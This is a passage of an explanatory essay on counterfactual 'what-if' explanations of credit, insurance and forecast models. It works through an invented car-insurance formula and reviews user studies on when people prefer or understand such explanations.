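# What-if explanations of predictions and offers: when people value them and how often to show them

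## What a what-if explanation is and what a designer has to decide

A what-if explanation describes how a model's output would differ if some of its inputs were different. The model may be a bank's credit score, an insurer's tariff or a utility's forecast of next month's bill, and the reader is usually the person the output is about. Research on what-if explanations belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated systems understandable, but they work just as well for a one-line formula.

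Take an invented car insurer that computes its yearly premium in euros like this:

premium = 300 + 0.02 × kilometres per year + 15 × hard-braking events per 1,000 km + 120 for street parking

A driver covers 15,000 km a year, brakes hard 8 times per 1,000 km and parks on the street. The insurer quotes 300 + 300 + 120 + 120 = 840 euros and can explain that figure in several ways. A feature-importance explanation lists the inputs that contributed most: mileage 300 euros, hard braking 120, street parking 120. User studies use "causal explanation" to mean a "because" sentence: "You pay 840 euros because you drive 15,000 km a year, brake hard 8 times per 1,000 km and park on the street." A counterfactual explanation states the effect of a particular change: "With 4,500 fewer km a year you would pay 750 euros."

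Only the counterfactual gives the driver a price for a different year of driving. The importance list comes close here because the formula is a plain sum, but the list depends on a baseline. The figures above compare the driver with a car that is never driven. Against an average customer with 12,000 km and 3 braking events, mileage adds 60 euros and braking adds 75, which reverses their order. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives a credit example with the same limitation. An applicant learns that income and loan amount weighed most in a refusal, but the weights don't show whether changing one or both would be enough for approval.

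There is also the what-if tool, an interface where the driver types in a mileage and sees the new premium. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), which sorts explanations for lay users into twelve forms, cites an older list of questions people ask automated systems, including "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to". The tool answers "what if", while the sentence about 4,500 km is closer to an answer to "how to".

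An insurer considering what-if explanations has to find out whether customers want them, and at what point in buying or renewing a policy. Within any legal limits, it has to choose which change to name and whether to offer a sentence or a tool. It also needs a display policy, which sets whether the explanation appears always, on request, or when a trigger such as a price rise occurs. Finally, it needs a way to tell whether the explanation did any good.

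### The nearest input with the wanted output

The usual definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they earned £45,000. The general form is that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else the same. Many statements fit this form, and Wachter and colleagues consider the ideal one to be the one that changes the values as little as possible. They call this the "closest possible world", a phrase from the philosophy of counterfactuals.

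In symbols, let x be the person's inputs, f the model and y′ the wanted output. The task is to find the inputs x′ that

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where d measures distance. This is training turned around: in training the data stay fixed while the model's weights vary, and here the model stays fixed while the inputs vary. In practice Wachter and colleagues minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) and keep raising λ until the output is close enough to the target.

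A lot hangs on d, since nobody can say offhand how many kilometres equal one braking event. Their suggestion is to divide each change by the median absolute deviation of that input (MAD, a measure of how far a typical customer lies from the median) and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose that in the insurer's data this deviation is 3,000 km for mileage and 2 for braking events. Reaching 750 euros by mileage alone takes 4,500 / 3,000 = 1.5 units, while reaching it by braking alone, from 8 events to 2, takes 3 units. The mileage change is therefore the nearer answer. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most inputs unchanged. With squared differences on the same scales, the nearest answer would be 3,600 fewer km and 1.2 fewer braking events, which would be an odd request.

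The recipe runs into two problems with parking. A garage lowers the premium to 720 euros, so a search for a premium of exactly 750 would have to pair the garage with 1,500 extra kilometres. Setting the target to "750 or less" solves this. The second problem arises if most customers park in the same way. The deviation for parking is then zero and the formula divides by zero, so the designer has to set by hand how much a change in parking counts.

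Wachter and colleagues had similar trouble with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, entrance-exam score and race. They searched for inputs that would give an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two valid values, the search returned grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for students who had 3.7 and 2.7. With the weighted distance, the grade-point averages stayed the same, and the search changed the exam score and, for some students, race.

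Even with a sensible distance measure, the nearest change may not be the one people want. Wachter and colleagues thought that several diverse counterfactuals would often be more useful than the single closest one. In a pilot with 20 crowd-workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the counterfactuals people preferred matched those selected by proximity in 63.81% of cases. The sample is very small, but the result is a reason to treat "nearest" as a starting point. Later methods add constraints to the search, such as requiring that the change be actionable, meaning that the person can make it themselves without unreasonable effort or expense.

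Fernández-Loría and colleagues credit David Martens and Foster Provost with a forerunner of the 2017 paper. In 2014, Martens and Provost explained a classifier's label for a document by finding the words whose removal would change that label.

### Understanding, contesting and changing the result

Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. A one-sentence explanation can serve all three purposes, though not always equally well.

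A counterfactual can help people contest a decision. If the insurer writes "with 2 braking events instead of 8 you would pay 750 euros", the driver learns that the six extra events add 90 euros to the price and has a reason to check the count. It may be wrong, for instance because the phone that recorded the events kept sliding off the dashboard. Without the explanation, a person who suspects an error has to go through all the data the company holds. A counterfactual can also reveal grounds for complaint even when it is no use as advice. In the law-school example, according to the explanations for the two black students in the sample of five, they would have had an average prediction if they had scored higher on the exam and been white. This is evidence that the prediction depended on race. The paper points out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

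Changing the result requires recourse, a person's practical ability to get a better decision by changing something about their situation. The advice is reliable only if the model stays the same. If the driver cuts 4,500 km but the insurer meanwhile raises its rate from 2 to 3 cents per kilometre, the new premium is 855 euros, more than before. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a company could freeze the model for that customer, or promise by contract to honour the stated result if the customer meets the terms within a given period. Even with a stable model, the customer may not be able to make the change. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) write in *Algorithmic Recourse* that counterfactuals inform people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". A commuter with no train line, for example, may be unable to cut 4,500 km.

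The purposes can also require different explanations. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, argue that an explanation meant for contesting a decision has to be faithful to the model and fairly complete, including factors the person cannot change. A recommendation for recourse can leave most of that out. A designer with only one line of text on a quote page has to choose which purpose to serve.

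### The model and the world

Lower mileage lowers the quote because the formula contains a charge per kilometre, but the formula is no evidence of whether driving less makes the driver safer. Wachter and colleagues state that their counterfactuals describe what a system "believes" and require no knowledge of real causes. They compare this to someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. That belief depends on the star sign, whether or not star signs have anything to do with trustworthiness. Counterfactuals are easy to produce for the same reason. As Fernández-Loría and colleagues note, anyone who can run the system can change an input and observe the output, which is rarely possible with the world outside it.

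Readers tend to confuse the two. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend each of nine factors to Tom, from an advanced degree to an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a low salary for Tom. The third was also told, for each factor, that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had had it. This third group gave higher recommendations than either of the others, although it rated the factors as no more predictive of salary than the group that saw only the prediction did. Degree and employment sector were exceptions, probably because people recommended them strongly anyway.

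A second experiment with 271 people repeated the finding and tried a remedy. Some participants also read a one-sentence note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes higher pay. With the note, recommendations fell back to the level of the groups that had seen a prediction without an explanation. The effect in the first experiment was small, and participants had nothing at stake when advising an imaginary friend, but it is still easy to mistake these correlations for causes.

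### What "a better result" means

How much this confusion matters depends on what the model's output is used for. When a bank decides whether to grant a loan, a better result means reaching the threshold for approval. If the bank requires a score of 600 and the applicant has 520, a change worth 50 points still leaves them refused. The threshold also sets the target for the search. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that refusing credit is different from forecasting default, since a bank may lend to a risky customer if the interest rate is high enough. An explanation of the default score can therefore miss the reason for the refusal.

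An offer such as the 840-euro premium has no threshold to cross, so someone has to choose the target. A better result is a lower price for the same cover, and the price falls by 2 cents for every kilometre not driven. The target of 750 euros was arbitrary, and "each 1,000 km less saves you 20 euros" would be just as true. Because the insurer sets the price with the formula, a true statement about the model is also true of the bill as long as the tariff doesn't change.

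Forecasts are harder because an action can change the forecast without changing the outcome. Suppose a utility predicts next month's energy bill partly from how often a customer opens its app, because thrifty customers happen to open it more. "If you opened the app daily, your forecast would be 12 euros lower" could be accurate but useless to a customer who wants a lower bill, since opening the app doesn't reduce energy use. König and colleagues distinguish acceptance (the model's output changes) from improvement (the real state changes). They imagine a hospital that screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms, where a visitor who takes cough drops may pass the screening while remaining just as infectious.

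They want recourse to aim at improvement for decisions too. A bank that guarantees loans to people who have changed only their score commits itself to misclassifying them, but without a guarantee those people may put in the effort and still be refused because the model has changed. Their approach requires causal knowledge, either a full causal model or at least a map of what affects what. Wachter and colleagues thought such models would be extremely difficult to build and explain to lay people, and possibly irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues' view seems right for an insurance quote, where the driver wants to know the price. It does not seem right for an energy forecast, because a customer who acts on the explanation is relying on the change it describes to cause the predicted result.

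What counts as "better" also determines whether a counterfactual is upward or downward. An upward counterfactual describes how the result could have been better ("in a garage, 720 euros"), and a downward one describes how it could have been worse ("with 5,000 more km, 940 euros").

### Liking an explanation, understanding it, acting on it

The insurer could ask its customers whether the sentence about 4,500 km was helpful, which would measure perceived value (preference, satisfaction, usefulness and trust). It could instead ask what they would pay with 12,000 km and 5 braking events, and count how many answers came near 735 euros. This would measure objective understanding, which is how well people predict or improve the model's output after seeing explanations. Or it could measure changed behaviour by comparing odometer readings a year later between customers who saw the sentence and customers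 who did not. A good result on either of the first two measures does not guarantee a change in behaviour.

In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), Domnich, Välja and colleagues had 206 people rate 30 counterfactuals on eight qualities, including feasibility, trust and overall satisfaction. These ratings measure perceived value. Most of them rose and fell together, which the researchers took as a sign that people judge an explanation as a whole. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne also collected ratings but added a test. Their 127 participants guessed whether various people were over the drink-driving limit, and after each guess saw a simulated app's answer. Depending on the group, the answer came with a "because" sentence, a counterfactual or a bare description. Participants then judged new cases without feedback or explanations,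 and their accuracy measured what they had learned.

Warren and colleagues worry about cases where ratings rise but accuracy does not. They cite an earlier study of an insulin app whose users felt they understood the system better but were no better at predicting it, and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

For a long time hardly anyone checked either measure. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 methods for generating counterfactuals and reported that only 21% had been tested on users. Its body text, however, counts 117 papers, of which 36 (31%) ran some kind of user study and 25 tested the method they proposed. Those 25 are 21% of the 117 papers, but would be 25% of 100 methods. On either count, at least three quarters of the methods relied on their inventors' intuition about what people find helpful. Only seven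 papers compared one method with another on real people, and many of the existing tests had few participants or compared giving a counterfactual with giving no explanation.

A newer count for explainable AI in general looks worse. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user trial", so they will have missed studies described in other words, and their figure does not show that testing with people has declined since 2021. For counterfactuals, such testing has continued. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) had 167 people rate counterfactuals to see whether the scores that developers compute agree with human judgement. These ratings, like those Domnich and colleagues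 gathered, are evidence only of perceived value.

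## Do people prefer what-if explanations to other kinds?

People generally don't prefer what-if explanations. In experiments with nearly 1,200 people, participants preferred feature-importance explanations for adverts and approved loans, and liked the two kinds about equally for refused loans. Smaller studies found situations where people did prefer a what-if explanation, mostly when they wanted a different result and could do something to get it. All of these studies measured perceived value, and none checked whether the explanations people preferred also helped them understand the model or act.

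### Turning choices into numbers

*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) uses a market research method called choice-based conjoint analysis. A phone maker using this method shows buyers pairs of phones that differ in battery, price and size, and works out from many choices how much each attribute counted. It does this instead of asking buyers directly how much they value battery life, because people tend to answer that everything matters. Ramon and colleagues applied the same method to explanations instead of products.

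Their explanations varied in format, length and specificity. The format was a counterfactual, a one-sided importance ranking (only the inputs that pushed towards the decision) or a two-sided ranking (also the inputs that pushed against it). Each explanation used three or six inputs, which were either specific, such as the website "fashionata.com", or general, such as "fashion". Every question paired a counterfactual with one of the rankings, and the two explanations also differed in length and specificity. In a typical question, respondents read about a woman called Vero who sees an advert selected from her browsing history, and chose which explanation they would prefer in her place.

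In the first study, 216 Americans from the online work platform Mechanical Turk made six choices about adverts and six about refused loans. In the second, 960 people made six choices about loans only. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of four situations: an approved or a refused loan, for either a laptop ($900 to $2,500) or a house ($100,000 to $180,000).

The analysis gives each level of each attribute a number, called its part-worth. Adding up the part-worths of an explanation gives its total appeal, V. The model then assumes that

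P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

If two explanations have equal totals, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An explanation whose total is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose total is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The part-worths are the numbers that best fit the choices people made. Six choices are too few to estimate one person's tastes reliably, so the researchers used hierarchical Bayes, which assumes that individual part-worths scatter around a population average and uses everyone's answers to improve each person's estimate. The figures below are the population averages.

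For adverts, the one-sided ranking had a part-worth of 0.765 and the counterfactual had −0.437. With everything else equal, that difference of 1.202 means an average respondent would choose the ranking 77% of the time. Respondents also preferred explanations with six inputs (0.324) to those with three (−0.324). If the counterfactual has six inputs and the ranking only three, the difference shrinks to 0.554 and an average respondent would choose the ranking 64% of the time.

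The part-worths within an attribute always add up to zero, so a negative number means that a format did worse than the average of the three. It doesn't mean that people would rather have no explanation, because the survey didn't include that option.

| Situation | Counterfactual | One-sided ranking | Two-sided ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted advert | −0.437 | 0.765 | −0.328 |
| Refused loan (first study) | 0.131 | −0.030 | −0.101 |
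| Approved laptop loan | −0.917 | 0.044 | 0.873 |
| Approved mortgage | −0.996 | 0.396 | 0.600 |
| Refused laptop loan | −0.154 | 0.038 | 0.116 |
| Refused mortgage | 0.023 | −0.023 | −0.001 |

People's preference against counterfactuals was clearest for approved loans. Based on these numbers, people would choose the two-sided ranking over the counterfactual 86% of the time for an approved laptop loan and 57% of the time for a refused one. The formats did not differ significantly for any of the refused loans.

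In the table, counterfactuals did about as well as rankings after a refusal, though the margin of error is wide enough to hide a modest preference either way. They were not clearly preferred in any of the six situations. These results support a weaker claim than Ramon and colleagues' summary that counterfactuals are unpopular unless they follow a negative outcome.

Only the format had stopped mattering to respondents in the refused-loan groups, who still had firm preferences about the content. The part-worth for specific inputs was 0.499 and 0.661 in these groups, compared with 0.493 and 0.483 in the approved groups. Careless answering would have pushed these part-worths towards zero too, so it is unlikely to explain the result for format.

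People preferred explanations that listed six inputs to those that listed three, except for refused laptop loans, where length made no clear difference. They preferred specific inputs for loans and general ones for adverts. Respondents also took a short test of how far people think before answering, made up of three puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. More reflective people more strongly preferred specific inputs in loan explanations. They didn't like counterfactuals any more than others did, and for approved laptop loans they liked them even less.

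### Why a refusal might make the difference

A counterfactual about an approved loan is downward, since it describes how the applicant could have lost the loan, and one about a refused loan is upward. Ramon and colleagues had predicted that this difference would matter, mainly because psychological research shows that people look for cases where something happens and neglect cases where it doesn't. Explaining a refusal by describing an approval fits this habit, while the reverse goes against it. They add that bad news makes people focus on avoiding bad outcomes, and that messages tend to work better when they match the reader's focus.

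A general taste for positive information should make two-sided rankings less popular than one-sided ones, because they include inputs that counted against the decision. That happened with adverts, but with approved loans the two-sided rankings did at least as well, which is a problem for the first argument. A simpler explanation is that people with an approved loan have little use for knowing how they might have been refused, while people who were refused may be able to use a description of what would have got them the loan. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because a counterfactual about a refused loan describes a positive outcome and may also be useful.

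Respondents also chose on behalf of a fictional person. The researchers expected people's own tastes to influence their answers, but they acknowledge mixed evidence on whether people decide for others as they would for themselves. Nobody in the study had lost a mortgage, and someone who has might care much more about what would change the decision, or might not want to hear about it at all.

The other limit is that the formats differed in more than their logic. Ramon and colleagues mention differences in visual presentation, numerical weights and double negatives, and suggest adding a graphic to counterfactuals. They therefore measured preferences between the formats as a whole, not between kinds of logic alone. The grammar may even have affected the comparison between approved and refused loans, which is otherwise the most trustworthy part of the study because of the random assignment. A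 counterfactual about an approval has to describe a loan that the bank would not have granted, a negative that a counterfactual about a refusal doesn't need.

### "Because" and "if" in a smart building

A much smaller study shows how much the wording can matter. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) describe software they built to write counterfactuals for homes and offices run by simple rules, such as "if the room is occupied and no meeting is on, play music". They tested it on 17 people they knew personally. Trapp (2024) describes the same study in more detail in *Generation of Counterfactual Explanations in Smart Environments*.

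Participants went through six scenes on slides. In the first four, they were new at an office and had to give a presentation at nine o'clock. In the last two, they were looking after a flatmate's plants. In each scene a device did something odd, and participants then ranked three slips of paper: a causal explanation ("because"), a counterfactual, and "no explanation".

| Scene | Counterfactual, in short | In a hurry? | Could they act on it? | Most often ranked first |
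|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Music starts playing | Off if a meeting were on | Yes | No | Causal |
| 2. Meeting room is locked | Open if it were not before 8:30 | Yes | No | Causal, by far |
| 3. Lights dim to 70% | Full brightness if a device were connected to the projector | Yes | Yes | Counterfactual, clearly |
| 4. Music stays off | On if no meeting were on | No | No | Counterfactual, clearly |
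| 5. Air conditioning runs in an unused room | Off if the door had been open for over 10 minutes and a window were open | No | Yes | Counterfactual, slightly |
| 6. Blinds stop halfway | Fully down if the plant lights were on | No | Yes | Counterfactual, slightly |

Across all scenes, participants ranked causal explanations first slightly more often than counterfactuals, but they also ranked them last more often. Five participants leaned towards causal explanations, four towards counterfactuals, and eight towards neither. "No explanation" was usually the least popular option.

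After the last scene, participants rated causal and counterfactual explanations on a five-point scale. Asked whether they liked the explanations "linguistically", they gave causal ones an average of 4.24 and counterfactuals 2.94. Trapp and colleagues present this as a rating of clarity, although the question was about liking. For content, causal explanations averaged 3.53 and counterfactuals 3.65, practically a tie given that individual ratings had standard deviations of 1.0 or more.

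The study's locked-door example best separates wording from content. The causal explanation was that it was before 8:30, and the counterfactual was that the door would be open if it was *not* before 8:30. Both contain the same information, yet 15 of the 17 participants put the causal version first. Several participants also complained that the counterfactuals were hard to follow. "If it were after 8:30" would have avoided this problem, so some of the dislike was probably for these particular sentences rather than for counterfactuals in general.

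Trapp and colleagues conclude that people prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they can act on them. Each rule fits five of the six scenes. The rule about acting fails in scene 4, but the causal explanation there was that "no rule was executed", which gave participants so little information that they would have preferred almost any alternative. The rule about time pressure fails in scene 3, where people about to present in a dim room strongly preferred the counterfactual, which gave them a way to get more light. If anything, this suggests that a usable fix matters more than having time to read, but it is only one scene.

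Another reason to be careful is that everyone saw the scenes in the same order. People preferred causal explanations in the first two scenes and counterfactuals in the rest, and Trapp notes that they may have needed time to get used to the unfamiliar grammar. The three hurried scenes were also the first three, and all took place in the office. The 2025 paper describes the counterfactual for the locked door as actionable and the one for the air conditioning as not, the reverse of the 2024 account. The table follows the 2024 account because visitors can open a door and a window but can't change the time.

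Seventeen participants are enough to detect a very large difference. If they had chosen by tossing coins, a split as lopsided as 15 to 2 would occur about once in 400 tries. But seventeen are too few to establish which kind of explanation people prefer overall. A 9-to-8 split, for example, would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 30% to 75%. Trapp ran no statistical tests for this reason. The conclusions about hurry and actionability rest on comparisons among six scenes, so recruiting many more participants for the same scenes would not have strengthened those conclusions much.

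The study also gives a reason not to rely on asking customers in advance which kind of explanation they prefer. Before the scenes, nine participants had said that an explanation should offer a solution more than a reason. Two of them went on to favour causal explanations, two favoured counterfactuals, and five had no clear favourite. At the end, some participants said their preferences were not what they had expected.

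### Counterfactuals can be easy to understand

Lay people do not always struggle with "if" sentences. For *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues ran an online experiment in early 2024 in which 280 people rated explanations of a model that classified loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Each participant saw either "plain" explanations ("because" sentences naming the most relevant inputs), counterfactuals, or "complex counterfactuals", which added an "even if" clause about a change that would have left the prediction the same. All three types came with one, two or three inputs.

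About 75% of participants found the ordinary counterfactuals understandable, compared with about 70% for each of the other types. About 40% found enough detail in the plain explanations, about 40% in the ordinary counterfactuals, and over half in the complex counterfactuals. More inputs made plain explanations easier to understand and complex counterfactuals harder, but didn't affect ordinary counterfactuals. The researchers describe this as a "sweet spot" at medium complexity.

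The pattern resembles the preference for six inputs over three that Ramon and colleagues found, in that people tolerate more detail than designers tend to assume. But Liedeker and colleagues had classed counterfactuals beforehand as more complex than plain explanations and less complex than the "even if" version. A high rating for counterfactuals could therefore come from their medium complexity or from some other feature of the format, and the study doesn't separate the two possibilities. The percentages are also preliminary and not fully consistent. Over 80% of ratings for explanations with two inputs were positive on understandability, yet the best combinations of type and length reached only about 75%.

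The study shows that counterfactuals can be at least as easy to understand as "because" sentences, but not which kind people would choose after being refused themselves. Each participant rated only one type of explanation, so none compared them. Participants had nothing at stake, since the applicants were strangers from an old German dataset, and the published results don't separate good predictions from bad ones.

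### People who want a better number

Preferences look different when people have a goal. Jin and colleagues put their twelve forms of explanation on paper cards and interviewed 32 lay people for about an hour each. Participants imagined tasks such as selling a house with an AI's price estimate and checking their diabetes risk. For each goal, they picked and ranked the cards that would help.

When the goal was a higher house price or a lower diabetes risk, participants regarded the counterfactual card as the most direct way to find out what to do. The card showed two cases with different predictions and highlighted their differences. One participant, thinking about renovations, called it "the only one that really tells me that I can do something". Others didn't understand the card, and some confused it with the feature-importance card because both highlighted inputs.

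Across the whole study, participants chose the feature-importance card in 143 of 248 possible cases and tended to rank it near the top. Some also used it for advice. One saw that body weight influenced the predicted diabetes risk more than exercise did and decided to focus on diet, although the card didn't show how much the risk would fall. Others looked at a curve of predicted risk against exercise to find the steep part, where a little more exercise would make a big difference. So people who want to improve a result look for what-if information in whatever explanation they get, not only in counterfactual sentences.

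Above all, participants looked for something they could change. One pointed out that weight can change but age can't. Another was disappointed by a card about house size and number of rooms because neither could be altered. This suggests that an insurer's what-if explanation could be worse than none if it is about something the customer can't change, although a single interview comment is weak evidence.

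The same card did badly in a task about learning to recognise birds, where there was nothing to improve. Some people valued it for showing how two similar species differ, but one worried about remembering the wrong bird. Jin and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 1,150 users of an online drawing game, in which counterfactual examples did not always improve people's opinion of the system and sometimes confused them.

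### What designers and specialists think

Product designers have seen little demand for what-if explanations. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM about what users of their AI products wanted to know. The practitioners discussed cards with different kinds of question and, if time allowed, sorted them by priority. Questions about why the system had made a particular prediction often ranked highest. The card for "what if" and "how to get a different result" did not rank high, and only three of the 170 user questions that practitioners recalled were of this kind.

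These are designers' impressions of their users, and the products mostly supported professionals such as doctors and supply-chain managers. These professionals work with predictions about patients, deliveries or stock, so they have less reason to ask how to get a better decision about themselves. Few commercial products offered what-if explanations at the time, and users may not ask for something they have never seen. When the interviewers raised the idea, several practitioners saw uses for it. One imagined supply-chain managers adjusting a recommendation to see how costs would change.

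The way Liao and colleagues sorted the questions may also have hidden some demand for what-if explanations. One practitioner, dissatisfied with the explanation that an item of clothing wouldn't sell because it was boot cut, wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have been different. That is a what-if question, but the researchers discuss it under "why" and "why not". Another practitioner said users ask why a delivery will be late so that they can decide what to do next. They can do nothing about the weather, but a quick call may fix a small problem. Here a "why" explanation serves the same purpose as a what-if explanation because the professional already knows which causes can be changed, but a customer looking at an insurance quote may not.

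Specialists who work with forecasts and offers were more positive about what-if explanations. In *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks*, Barbu, Domnich and colleagues (2024) used questionnaires and interviews to find out what explanations people wanted for models of diabetes risk, delivery-slot prices for online groceries, and household energy use. Three doctors answered the diabetes questionnaire, and one retail expert and six others answered the retail one. For energy, the paper gives a total of six respondents in one place and a larger group in another.

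The doctors liked feature-importance graphs best, followed by written explanations and rules. They valued counterfactuals as a way to help patients understand their risk and keep to their treatment. People in retail liked using counterfactuals to see the effect of business decisions such as adding delivery slots. Energy and facility managers saw them as useful for comparing scenarios. Barbu and colleagues recommend basing explanations on feature importance and supplementing them with counterfactuals.

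With so few respondents, this is closer to expert opinion than a measurement. The opinions are also mostly about other people's needs or the firm's own decisions. The researchers wrote a separate questionnaire for grocery customers, whom they expected to want simple explanations of their offers, but they report only decision-makers' retail preferences. A retailer's interest in what would happen if it added a delivery slot is weak evidence that a customer wants to know that the same delivery would be cheaper on Tuesday.

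### Does it take an unwelcome result and a change within reach?

One hypothesis that would explain much of this is that people value a what-if explanation when they dislike the result and can make a change that would improve it.

The best evidence for the first condition comes from the random assignment in the loan experiment. The counterfactual's part-worth was around −0.95 when the loan was approved and close to zero when it was refused, so an unwelcome result removed the counterfactual's disadvantage without giving it an advantage. This fits the hypothesis if many respondents doubted that the fictional applicant could make the change, but that is a guess, because Ramon and colleagues did not vary how achievable the changes were.

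A result doesn't have to be unwelcome for people to want a what-if explanation. A homeowner may be happy with an estimate and still want to know what would raise it, as the participants of Jin and colleagues did. The energy managers wanted to compare scenarios without having received any bad news. These people all have a result they would like to improve or a decision that depends on it. The approved loans don't contradict this, because the counterfactuals described how the applicant could have lost the loan. The applicant might still want to know what would have lowered the interest rate. The experiment is evidence against downward counterfactuals after good news, but it doesn't show how people would receive upward ones.

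The evidence for the second condition is weaker, because nobody assigned it at random. In the smart building, people preferred counterfactuals in the three scenes where they wanted to solve a problem and could carry out the fix, which involved the lights, the air conditioning and the blinds. In the scene with the locked door, people wanted a change they couldn't make and preferred the causal explanation, but the awkward double negative alone could explain that. No scene offered an easy change that people didn't want to make, so it is unclear whether people need both conditions or whether a change within reach would be enough. The interviews by Jin and colleagues also support the second condition, because people looked for inputs they could control and lost interest in the rest.

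The hypothesis also doesn't account for wording. A customer with an unwelcome price and an easy way to lower it may still dislike a sentence with two negatives in it, and the ratings from the smart building suggest that bad phrasing does a lot of harm. But the people in the credit study had no stake in the result and nothing to change, and they still found counterfactuals slightly easier to understand than "because" sentences. A what-if explanation evidently doesn't need either condition to be easy to understand, though it may need them to be useful.

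The amended hypothesis predicts that the driver with the 840-euro quote will welcome "with 4,500 fewer km a year you would pay 750 euros" if they want a lower price and could drive less. This explanation should be less welcome to a commuter with no alternative to the car, and "with 5,000 more km you would pay 940 euros" should interest hardly anyone except a driver planning a longer commute. These predictions are reasonable, but they extrapolate from studies that used fictional people's loans, slides of a smart office and cards about imaginary houses. None of these studies showed participants a price, refusal or forecast of their own.

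## At which moments people want an explanation

A driver whose policy renews at last year's price has little reason to read an explanation of the price. If it has gone up from 780 to 840 euros, the same driver may want to know why, or how to get back to 780. The rise is unwelcome and perhaps surprising, it may be a lot of money to this driver, and there is still time to do something about it. Each of these four conditions could trigger an explanation, but they tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters.

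### Thinking about what might have been

People often imagine alternatives to what happened without being asked to, which psychologists call counterfactual thinking. *Counterfactual Thought* (Byrne, 2016) reviews the research on it. People do it after lucky wins, but more often after bad events such as accidents and failures. They usually imagine how things could have gone better. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) notes that unexpected results also prompt it.

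Roese and Epstude (2017) argue in *The functional theory of counterfactual thinking* that counterfactual thoughts help people prepare to pursue their goals and manage their feelings. *Improving Physical Task Performance with Counterfactual and Prefactual Thinking* describes two ways this preparation could work. The first depends on what the thought is about: a runner who thinks "if only I had trained harder" may form the intention to train harder. The second does not depend on the content, as the thought may make the runner generally more motivated or open to other options. Experiments support a link to behaviour. In one study that Byrne reviews, people who thought about how they could have done better at solving anagrams kept trying for longer on the next ones than people who thought about how they could have done worse.

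Explainable AI researchers often cite this psychology as a reason to give people counterfactual explanations. According to Kuhl and colleagues, people commonly assume such explanations are intuitive because of it. But the psychology is about thoughts that people come up with themselves, and a counterfactual from an insurer may not have the same effect. And when people reflect on a past event, Byrne reports, they offer about twice as many causal explanations ("I didn't meet new people because I didn't go to the party") as counterfactual ones, which take more mental effort.

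### An unwelcome result

In the loan experiment by Ramon and colleagues, counterfactuals did badly after an approval and about as well as other formats after a refusal. *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023) looked at what people ask when they can choose. Its 89 participants pretended to be three patients in turn. For each patient, they saw a prediction of high or low risk of a coronary event with a short "because" explanation, and then had to pick at least three of six follow-up questions. Their assigned goal was to understand the AI's reasoning for one high-risk patient, to change the prediction for the other, and to keep the prediction for the low-risk patient.

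For both high-risk patients, the top-ranked question was which changes would lead to a low-risk prediction. One of them, a 57-year-old man, could get one by lowering his total cholesterol from "high" or by improving his HDL cholesterol from "borderline" to "optimal". Participants ranked this question first even when they only had to understand the AI, not change its prediction.

For the low-risk patient, the top question was which changes would leave the prediction the same, followed by which changes would make it different. A different prediction here means a high risk, so answering the second question requires a downward counterfactual. Downward counterfactuals can apparently be useful after good news if people could lose the good result, and a low risk of heart disease is easier to lose than a loan the bank has already approved.

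Each goal belonged to a different patient, so the experiment can't separate the effect of bad news from the effect of the goal. But together with the psychology, it makes an unwelcome result a reasonable time to show a what-if explanation. Imagining a better outcome can also cause regret, so an insurer that tells customers how they could have paid less should expect some to be annoyed with themselves or with the insurer.

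### A surprising result

In their other experiment, Maruf and colleagues asked 83 people to guess an outcome, then showed them the AI's prediction and two explanations side by side. About half played the director of a childcare centre that has to accept or wait-list children. The rest played a telecoms sales representative who wants to know which customers will leave.

The basic explanation averaged 29 words and gave the conditions that led to the prediction. The longer one had about 60 words and added why someone might have expected a different result. In one case, the reason was that children with good current childcare are more likely to be put on the waiting list than to get priority (54% against 11%). But among children of average health whose parents have challenging jobs, those with good childcare almost always get priority. The longer explanation is contrastive because it explains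 why the system gave one result and not another. It isn't a what-if explanation, because it doesn't describe a change and its effect.

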